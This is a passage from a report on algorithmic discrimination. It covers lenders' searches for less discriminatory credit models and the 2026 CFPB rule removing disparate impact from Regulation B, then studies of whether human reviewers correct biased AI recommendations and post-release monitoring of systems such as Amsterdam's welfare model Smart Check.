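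Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described a simple search called drop-one analysis. Testers remove one input, retrain the model, and record its performance and the gap between groups, then put the input back and repeat with the next one. For a model with 50 inputs, this produces 50 alternatives. They do not try any of the 1,225 ways of removing two inputs or change how the model combines the ones that remain. If they remove postcode, a complex model may recover much of the same information from rent and time at an address. Several interviewees said the method no longer worked for modern models, but the former regulator said companies tended not to go much further.

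A few lenders search far more widely. They build thousands of candidate models with different inputs and training settings, keep those whose performance is within 1–2% of the best, and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. One engineer's firm set a budget for the search and used results by group to guide it. Another engineer had used generative adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other, and found them much more effective than drop-one analysis.

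A lender could search for a fairer model indefinitely, since the next candidate might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a procedure for showing that a firm has searched enough, based on statistical estimates of how much more searching would help. A bank could use it to explain to a regulator why it stopped after 2,000 models, although someone would still have to decide how small a likely improvement must be before the bank can ignore it. The bank should also retest the chosen model on applicants whose records it did not use in the search, because the smallest gap among thousands of candidates may be partly due to chance.

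### How the tolerance decides the result

In this invented example, the bank measures a model's performance by its AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid than to one who defaulted. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The search has produced two alternatives to the original model. The bank would approve half of the applicants from group A with any of the three models.

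| Model | AUC | Loss of AUC | Impact ratio | Approved per 1,000 applicants from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | None | 0.72 | 360 |
| Candidate X | 0.795 | 0.6% | 0.81 | 405 |
| Candidate Y | 0.77 | 3.8% | 0.90 | 450 |

If the bank tolerates no loss of performance, it keeps the baseline, which fails the four-fifths rule. If it tolerates a 1% loss, it can choose X, which narrowly passes. At 5%, it can also choose Y, which has the smallest gap and approves 90 more people per 1,000 from group B than the baseline. The models and test results are the same in each case, so whoever sets the tolerance effectively chooses the model.

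The percentage also depends on how the bank calculates it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so the bank could measure the loss as a percentage of the baseline's 0.30 advantage over chance. X then loses 1.7% and Y loses 10%, so the 1% tolerance excludes X and the 5% tolerance excludes Y. The lenders in the study also used different measures of performance. Some used the AUC, and others used overall accuracy, forecast financial losses, or the KS statistic, which measures how well the scores separate people who repay from people who default.

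Lenders nearly always set their tolerances case by case. The staff responsible for the model's reliability wanted to give up as little performance as possible, while the fair-lending staff would accept a small loss for a much smaller gap. The two sides argued until they agreed. One outside specialist had worked with modellers who claimed that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful, far less than a realistic test could measure reliably. Another described modellers who would reject an alternative with a KS of 0.49 because the original scored 0.5. The former regulator knew of several companies that accepted no loss of performance, citing their interest in profit.

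One argument for a strict tolerance is that slightly worse predictions across a large portfolio can mean many more defaults, which hurt borrowers as well as the bank. Another is that the legal test requires an alternative that meets the lender's need equally well. However, the specialist who described the KS dispute pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it. If the bank in the example would let its AUC fall from 0.80 to 0.76 without retraining the model, it cannot easily argue that Y's 0.77 is unacceptable.

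Some interviewees wanted regulators to settle the matter by publishing a number, which would have given fair-lending staff more than persuasion to rely on. But the lack of detailed rules had also allowed some lenders to try better search methods, and Black and colleagues think an official list of methods might have discouraged this.

### Keeping group data from the builders

At many lenders, the people who build a model cannot see applicants' race or ethnicity, or even estimates of it. Only the separate unit that checks their work, the second of the three lines of defence, has this data. At some lenders, the builders may not see the test results either. One engineer explained that when a model failed, the fair-lending unit told the builders to change it, but the builders did not know how.

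Lenders keep data on applicants' race from the people who build their models because of the law on disparate treatment. They fear that if builders know applicants' race, someone could accuse them of putting it into the model. Many lenders go further and assume that they may not use group data at any stage of development, which rules out many of the methods researchers have designed to reduce gaps between groups during training. Black and colleagues disagree with this interpretation of the law, but found that lenders followed it because regulators accepted keeping group data from builders and had not clearly approved the newer methods.

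Separating the builders from the testers makes models harder to repair. The builders of the personal-loan model might remove postcode, wait for another test, learn only that the model has failed again, and have to guess what to remove next. The testers need time to learn how a complicated model works before they can search for alternatives. One interviewee said that the arrangement required two complete modelling teams. Some people were so frustrated that they left their jobs. An independent check is still valuable, but the lender can share the results with the builders.

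Some lenders have begun to relax the separation. In one arrangement, the builders finish the best-performing model they can and formally end that stage before testing the model for disparate impact. Another lender gives its builders an automatic tool that estimates the gap without showing them anyone's race or ethnicity. The lender limits how often they can run it, because a builder who tried 150 versions could work out the group data indirectly.

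A third approach is to use group data only to compare models after training. Lawyers at one lender approved a search of this kind because race did not directly enter any model. This approach scores every applicant with the same formula, unlike a system with separate pass marks for each group. But the lender chooses that formula partly for its effect on racial groups, and the more it uses the group results to guide its search, the more the chosen model resembles one trained on group data. People who regard any attention to racial outcomes as unequal treatment will object to both methods.

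### The business decision and the justification memo

The fair-lending unit can recommend an alternative model, but a business manager usually decides whether to use it. An engineer told Black and colleagues that an executive could decide that an alternative was not worth its cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. A lawyer at another lender did not think anyone expected the company to make unprofitable decisions. Fair-lending staff sometimes appealed to colleagues' consciences instead, for example by asking whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing.

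When a lender wants to use a model despite a disparate impact, its staff often write a justification memo for regulators. According to one interviewee, the memo describes the model and lists its inputs, performance and test results. It also records whether the search found any workable alternatives and why the lender adopted or rejected them. If the bank kept its baseline model, its staff would have to explain in the memo why raising the impact ratio from 0.72 to 0.81 did not justify a 0.6% loss of AUC.

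Such a memo gives an examiner a specific decision to challenge, but lenders can end up doing the work only to produce the memo. One engineer, who had also been a regulator, said many institutions cared more about whether a search looked credible to regulators than whether it found better models. Some lenders defended gaps by citing projected losses of profit, while others argued that their methods were standard in the industry and didn't look for an alternative. A lawyer said their firm often didn't test models that used ordinary credit data, because the staff weren't sure what they would change.

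NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* shows that, until July 2026, the official commentary on the credit rules supported a defence of business need only if the lender could not reasonably meet that need as well by less discriminatory means. A lender that never looked for another model had no sound basis for saying whether it could.

### Why examinations mattered more than lawsuits

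Lenders did this work mainly because regulators inspected them. Financial regulators, including the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, can send examiners to a lender even if nobody has complained. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, by contrast, relies almost entirely on complaints from workers and job applicants. This is a serious limitation when a model makes the decision, because rejected applicants seldom know how the model treated anyone else.

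A lawyer at a lender told Black and colleagues that the firm worried more about regulators than about lawsuits because "we go through fair lending exams all the time". The firm searched for alternatives and documented the searches largely to avoid an unpleasant examination. At another company, the fair-lending team used news of other lenders' settlements with regulators to argue for higher standards. An interviewee who knew the insurance industry had seen no regular testing for bias there and thought insurers would not start unless required to. This comparison is weak evidence because insurers differ from banks in other ways, but people in several roles also attributed lenders' behaviour to pressure from regulators.

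Examinations also influenced which characteristics lenders left out of their tests. The law covers characteristics such as age, religion and national origin, but one engineer said that firms tested mostly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Examinations are confidential, which may encourage lenders to speak frankly but keeps outsiders from learning which methods regulators accept.

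Oversight that depends on regulators' discretion can also change quickly. The CFPB announced in a memo, before it amended any regulation, that it would no longer assess lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone. Black and colleagues say this essentially ended its reviews of potential disparate impact. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

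### The 2026 credit rule

The CFPB went further on 22 April 2026, when it published a rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on 21 July. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply to credit, but the new text states that the Act provides no such test. A neutral-looking input is still illegal if a lender designs or uses it as a proxy to intentionally favour or disadvantage a group. In the CFPB's view, however, the bank in the example could now keep its baseline model without violating the Act, even though X performs nearly as well, as long as the bank did not intend to discriminate.

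In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB bases its main argument on the wording of the Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that refer to the consequences of an action, with phrases such as "otherwise make unavailable". The CFPB found no such reference in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on congressional committee reports, but the CFPB considered these too weak to outweigh the text. The CFPB also worried that fear of liability might lead lenders to consider race when designing their policies, or to avoid innovations that could widen access to credit.

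Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics replied that the Supreme Court had used "on the basis of" when it recognised disparate impact in *Griggs*, shortly before Congress passed the credit law. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. Critics also noted that in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that does not mention effects either. The CFPB answered that a nearby exemption for property appraisers would be pointless unless that section of the Fair Housing Act covered disparate impact, and that the credit law has no comparable exemption.

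The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact in credit. One federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has held that it does, and two others have assumed so without deciding. The CFPB's reading is therefore defensible, but it breaks with how federal agencies have interpreted the Act for nearly 50 years. Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination.

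Critics also complained that the CFPB gave no example of a lender using protected characteristics to avoid liability. Interviews by Black and colleagues offer some evidence. Many lenders reacted to the law by keeping group data away from model builders, which is almost the opposite of what the agency feared. Its concern applies better to the few lenders that used results broken down by race to choose among thousands of models.

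The political disagreement over the rule is wider than the legal one. In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, presented the change as part of the administration's removal of race-based policies from government. Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, called it an open invitation for big banks and technology firms to discriminate.

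### What courts and states may still require

The CFPB's revised regulation cannot change the Act itself. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that borrowers can still sue under the Act and argue that it covers disparate impact. Judges do not have to accept the CFPB's interpretation, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on what unclear laws mean.

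Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on disparate impact, but as NCLC points out, borrowers can still rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, much depends on state law. Courts and state agencies have interpreted New York's and Illinois's fair-lending laws to cover disparate impact. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. In September, 14 state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil-rights protections in lending and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

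Two lawsuits seek to overturn the federal change. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, arguing that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the CFPB did not respond adequately to comments. The National Urban League and an association of community-development groups sued in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). If the courts restore the old text, the bank may again have to justify its baseline model under federal law.

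In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact that covers home loans. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association says that people can challenge a lender under the rule with national or census figures instead of data on its applicants, and need not show that a gap is statistically meaningful. The lender must then prove that no less discriminatory method would achieve the same goal. The association argues that the safest response would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids in credit decisions.

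If the association describes the rule correctly, a lender could face a claim over a gap due to chance. The objection about race is strongest when the lender picks one of thousands of otherwise similar models because of its results by race. No judge had ruled on these arguments when the association sued.

### How lenders may change their programmes

Lenders and their advisers have given mixed signals about what they will do. One anonymous commenter told the CFPB that banks were unlikely to materially change the structure of their fair-lending programmes, because states and private individuals could still bring disparate-impact claims. A few commenters asked the agency to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own decisions, which suggests that some wanted to continue testing. But a trade association for credit unions welcomed the greater flexibility.

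According to Romero, the mortgage bankers' association claims in its lawsuit that every member lending in New Jersey must now spend money to check whether its underwriting, pricing and servicing produce uneven results. The association has an interest in emphasising the cost, but its claim fits the view that some testing will continue because of state law.

Lenders could keep their fair-lending units but have them do less. The people Black and colleagues interviewed worried more about examinations than lawsuits, and federal regulators have cut back on examinations. One lawyer said their institution would not carry out the review if it faced no legal risk. A bank that wanted to save money could return to drop-one analysis instead of testing thousands of candidate models, or reduce its tolerance from 1% to zero. In the example, it would then keep the baseline, and 45 fewer of every 1,000 applicants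 from group B would get a loan than with candidate X.

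## Whether human reviewers catch biased recommendations

Many organisations give the final decision to a human reviewer, who sees the AI system's recommendation in an individual case and can accept or override it. They hope the reviewer will catch unfair recommendations that earlier tests missed. Reviewers have done so in some workplaces, but in others they have followed biased recommendations or added a bias of their own.

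### Three ways to involve a person

In human-in-the-loop review, a person takes part in every decision, as when a recruiter reads each application next to the software's recommendation and then decides whom to interview. In human-on-the-loop review, the software passes and rejects applicants by itself while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, give medicine as a typical setting for the first and industrial robots for the second. The European Commission's experts described a third arrangement in 2019, human-in-command, in which a person decides whether, when and how to use the system.

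An employer can have a recruiter, someone who monitors a dashboard and the head of human resources all oversee its hiring software. The recruiter knows a lot about one applicant but very little about the pattern across hundreds. The person monitoring the dashboard may notice that the software passes 52% of group A and 31% of group B, but not that it misread a particular CV. The head of human resources can stop using the software, but only has reason to if one of the others reports a problem.

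### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

From December 2027, providers of stand-alone high-risk systems such as the hiring software will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

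- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

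In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out that the provider chooses the safeguards although the deployer knows far more about how people will use the system. The Act doesn't require the two to agree on safeguards before the system is first used. For example, the software company might supply a clear override button, but the employer might then give each recruiter 300 applications a day, leaving little time to use it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the law's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that lead people to over-rely on machines.

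Inspectors also have no clear way to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. An employer can document that its recruiters attended a course on automation bias, but attendance is poor evidence that they would notice a biased recommendation.

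### The European experiment with recruiters and bankers

The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on whether reviewers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. As a stand-in for work, each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a small loan that tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how well each applicant had actually performed.

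They used these results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models included gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left both out.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

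| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Participants favoured women | Participants favoured Germans |
| Fair model | No measurable bias | Bias not reduced |
| Generic model | Participants favoured men | Participants favoured Germans |

Participants followed the fair and the generic model equally often, but did not follow either very often. Even when the model's overall grade clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. But the generic model's limited influence was still enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men.

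The experiment did not establish why people treated the two models alike, but its design and results suggest possible reasons. Each participant saw only one model, so nobody could compare them. Participants earned money for picking high performers but not for avoiding discrimination, and the generic models predicted performance better (about 91% accuracy in hiring, against 85% for the fair one). Participants' own preferences also affected their choices as much with either model as with no model.

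Follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers produced similar findings. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own sense of fairness, they put the company first. They believed they could judge an applicant's situation better than a model could, but said they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the model.

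EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second needs qualifying because participants ignored so much of the generic model's advice that they probably reduced the effect of its strong preference for men. The stakes were also only a few euros, and no real jobs depended on the decisions.

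### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters doing their ordinary work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contact about 20 of them per vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of 100 candidates recommended by an algorithm, which they can examine or skip before searching for themselves. Names, photographs, birth dates and gender are hidden.

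The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each way of working, it divides the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were contacted at the same rate. The figure for the algorithm alone is calculated as if Jobindex had contacted its top recommendations without review.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
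|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters alone, skipping the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who examined the list, all candidates | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – found in their own search afterwards | 0.88 |

The combination of recruiter and algorithm had the smallest gap. However, recruiters decided when to examine the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the vacancies rather than the way of working. A comparison within the same vacancies is firmer evidence. Where recruiters examined the list, the algorithm's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 and the recruiters' choices from the list raised it to 0.79, which corrected part of the algorithm's imbalance.

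It is less clear how they did this without seeing anyone's gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been trying, perhaps unconsciously, to build a varied shortlist. Closer reading may also have helped, since the ratio rose from 0.65 among candidates whose summaries recruiters saw to 0.74 among those they clicked on and 0.79 among those they contacted.

The ratios compare women and men across the whole database, whatever their qualifications, so a low ratio is not evidence that a recruiter passed over a better-qualified woman. A vacancy for an electrician, for example, will produce a list of mostly men. But when the researchers compared candidates within each of 87 job categories, they found that recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in about 85% of the categories.

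### Other experiments and field evidence

Reviewers sometimes adopt a system's bias much more readily than the European professionals did. Kaya and Bogers cite a 2025 experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in which 528 people screened CVs with help from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the AI favoured one race, they followed that preference up to 90% of the time. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) summarises research by Glickman and Sharot, which found that biased AI can also amplify people's existing biases, and does so more than contact with other people does.

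Experienced staff in real institutions have often been harder to sway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a selective American university that gave admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The researchers built two equally defensible models and chose at random which model's score the officers saw. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applications. For these applications, admission was 0.42 percentage points more likely when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

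The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. Still, the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed, and the margin of error allows for a true effect of up to about one point, which would be a sizeable change for an individual applicant. The experiment also tested arbitrary differences between scores rather than a bias against one group.

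Lee and colleagues also review field studies in which staff corrected a system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports about children to investigate. Cheng and colleagues found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that the screeners' decisions reduced it to 9%. In another study of child-welfare screening, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

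Albright found that judges in Kentucky, by contrast, widened the racial gap in detention before trial. A reform had given them a recommended default for bail, based on a risk score, and they overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Kentucky's judges and Allegheny County's screeners were both experienced professionals with the power to override, so experience and authority are not enough to predict whether reviewers will reduce a gap or widen it.

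### Why reviewers miss bias

Reviewers may defer to the machine. Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations. A high-quality AI can make this worse. In Dell'Acqua's study of AI-assisted recruiting, experienced recruiters who had one did worse than inexperienced recruiters, an effect he called "falling asleep at the wheel".

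Reviewers' attitudes to AI also matter. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference. The study did not test fairness, but a recruiter who generally trusts software is probably also less likely to question a rejection.

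Other reviewers reject the system's recommendations and follow their own prejudice, as the Kentucky judges may have done. Fixing the software does not correct that prejudice. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which people chose from shortlists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias for some professions but not for those where people had strong preferences. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people still took nationality into account when using the fair model, which ignored it.

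Some reviewers lack the time, information or authority to do better. Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, which Kaya and Bogers think may explain why the gender ratio varied from month to month. Even a little extra work can discourage corrections. When Beck and colleagues required participants to type in the right figure each time they rejected one, participants rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. An employer creates the same incentive by making recruiters write a justification whenever they override a recommendation, but not when they accept one.

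Finally, a reviewer who looks at one case at a time cannot see a difference between groups. Suppose a new version of the hiring software still passes 80% of the qualified applicants from group A but only 60% of those from group B. A qualified person from B is then twice as likely to be wrongly denied an interview. But if there are 60 qualified people in A and 30 in B, the software wrongly rejects 12 from each group. Even a conscientious recruiter who read every rejected application would find the same number of mistakes in both groups and might conclude that the software was unbiased.

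The recruiter could still correct the outcome by overturning these 24 rejections, even without noticing the pattern. But she would have to recognise qualified applicants better than the software does. If she judges people by the same standards as the earlier recruiters whose ratings trained it, she will agree with many of the rejections.

### Fairness explanations

One proposed remedy is to show reviewers, as they decide, how biased a system is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried this with 48 Americans who had no expertise in criminal justice. Half were Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. They read profiles based on real criminal records and decided whether to grant parole. Each participant did this without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed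 racial bias. The order varied between participants.

Daish and colleagues simulated both the AI and the charts. The recommendations were right half the time, and a random-number generator produced the bias figures. For each participant, they calculated the difference between the shares of Black and white candidates refused parole, ignoring which group was refused more often. They did the same for men and women. The average gaps were smallest with the charts, and they concluded that the explanations made people fairer.

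This conclusion has a serious problem. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts. A gap calculated from four people per group will usually be larger than one calculated from 16 per group, even if the participant has no bias. The last column of the table gives the average gap for someone who decided every case by tossing a coin.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap from coin tosses |
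|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 23 points | 27 points |
| With AI | 16 | 19 points | 19 points | 20 points |
| With AI and bias chart | 32 | 14 points | 12 points | 14 points |

Chance could therefore account for nearly all of the improvement. Daish and colleagues judged from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers would not matter, but the coin-toss figures are hard to reconcile with that. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the question.

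The other results give little reason to expect a large benefit from the charts. Participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the charts and 57% with them, which was not a significant difference. Their accuracy stayed at about 60%, and they rated the version with charts as harder to use. They correctly identified the direction of the AI's supposed bias only 60% of the time.

Explanations can also mislead reviewers. Corrêa and colleagues cite research showing that people often take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without studying the explanation. A recruiter who learns that the software underrates group B still doesn't know which of B's rejected applicants it underrated. She might raise all their ratings a little, but that would mean treating applicants differently because of their group.

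### Written guidance on overriding

The professionals in the European experiment asked for clearer rules on when to override recommendations, and EU Policy Lab recommends such rules. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that officials who review automated matches in checks on air passengers need clear and precise rules. Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14.

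The employer could tell recruiters to override the hiring software's rejection when the application contains evidence of a required skill that the software missed, and to name that evidence. It could forbid them to override a pass because an applicant "would not fit in", since that reason leaves plenty of room for prejudice. The employer should also tell recruiters what to do when they suspect a pattern of biased recommendations, since overriding one recommendation will not fix the pattern.

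None of these studies tested whether such guidance reduces bias, and the experiment on emissions data suggests it has limits. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though these rules appeared in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. Recruiters will probably need practice on worked cases as well as written guidance.

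### Monitoring overrides by group

An employer can also record every override and compare override rates across groups. Suppose the software passes 52 of 100 applicants from group A and 31 of 100 from group B, and recruiters then override 16 of these decisions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the software | 52 | 31 |
| Passes that recruiters reversed | 2 | 5 |
| Rejections that recruiters reversed | 6 | 3 |
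| Final number of interviews | 56 | 29 |

Each change might look reasonable in its own file, but together they lower the ratio between the groups' interview rates from 0.60 to 0.52. Neither a fairness test of the software alone nor a report giving only the overall override rate of 8% would show this. In Kentucky, the same kind of comparison showed that judges departed from the default more harshly for Black defendants.

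However, if the software wrongly rejects more people from B, a good reviewer should reverse more of B's rejections, so equal override rates are not necessarily the right target. The employer also cannot tell from the figures which overrides were correct. To check, a second recruiter could judge a sample of the disputed applications without seeing the software's recommendation or the first recruiter's decision. With only 16 changes, the difference could also be due to chance, so the employer would need several months of data to draw conclusions about a team, and longer for an individual.

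EU Policy Lab suggests giving reviewers data on their own decisions and possible biases. This would provide some of the feedback that the interviewed professionals lacked, but the experiment did not test it. The way the work is organised may also matter more than differences between individuals. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance, so retraining a few of them would have achieved little.

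### Testing the person and the system together

The studies are a strong reason to test reviewers and software together before release. The Joint Research Centre's fair models ignored nationality, so testing the models alone would have missed the bias users added. At Jobindex, testing the algorithm alone would have overstated the gap among the candidates recruiters contacted.

The employer could run such a test with past applications whose details it has checked. It would randomly assign recruiters to work without the software, with the version it plans to use, or with a deliberately biased version. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the software changes the gap in interview rates, and the third group would show whether recruiters notice the bias. If they don't, the employer should not rely on them as a safeguard and should set a stricter limit on the gap in the software's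 recommendations. Every recruiter should judge the same number of applications, to avoid the flaw in the parole study.

The test should also reproduce ordinary working conditions, including the usual time per application and any form recruiters have to complete to override a recommendation. A small employer may have too few recruiters for a reliable result. It could ask the software company to run the test with staff from several customers, although recruiters at other employers might work under different pressures.

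Recruiters who know they are taking part in a test may also be more careful than usual, and their habits can change later. Stevenson and Doleac found that after Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges used them less over time. The employer would therefore have to repeat the comparison after release.

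## Trial runs, monitoring after release and withdrawal

A system can pass its tests and still become unfair once people start using it. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Organisations can limit the harm by trying a system on a few real cases first, monitoring it after full release and deciding in advance what would make them withdraw it.

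### How a system becomes unfair in use

The people a system is used on may differ from those in the test data. The hiring software might work equally well for men and women who apply to banks, but less well for applicants to hospitals, where more of the women may have taken career breaks. Conditions can also change after release, which engineers call drift. If a local factory closes, an employer may receive hundreds of applications from experienced workers whose CVs differ from any in the training data. Healthcare Dive warns that changes in a hospital's environment can make the hospital's AI products perform worse over time.

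An organisation can cause problems by changing how it uses a system. An employer that raises the pass mark can widen the gap in selection rates between groups without changing the software. Recruiters who used to read every rejected application may stop doing so when they are busy.

A system's decisions can also distort the data used to train its next version. Suppose a city pays benefits to 500 people in each of two groups, A and B, and 10% of each group have made an error on their forms. The city's model selects 100 people from B and 50 from A for investigation, and investigators find ten errors in B and five in A. If the city retrains the model on these results and treats everyone else as error-free, B will appear to have twice A's error rate. The new model will then select even more people from B. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit,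 advises cities to avoid such feedback loops by also selecting some cases at random and some on experts' judgement. In this example, a random sample would show that the two groups make errors equally often.

Staff can strengthen the feedback loop by looking harder for evidence that a model's high scores are right. Until 2020 the Dutch benefits agency used a model to pick out risky claims for childcare and rent allowances. According to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), officials told the consultancy PwC that they may have searched claimants' documents extra carefully to confirm high scores. The model flagged people with low incomes, single mothers and people without Dutch nationality relatively often, and these groups went through repeated checks, sometimes without cause.

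### Amsterdam's model for welfare applications

Amsterdam wanted to avoid such failures when it began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces their main article, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis.

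Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each social assistance application for irregularities and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted the Smart Check model to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find a higher proportion of real problems. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city forecast that the model would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

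The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score, and it flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each piece of information affects the score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked the flag, another investigated if necessary and a third decided on the application.

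#### Who approved and who objected

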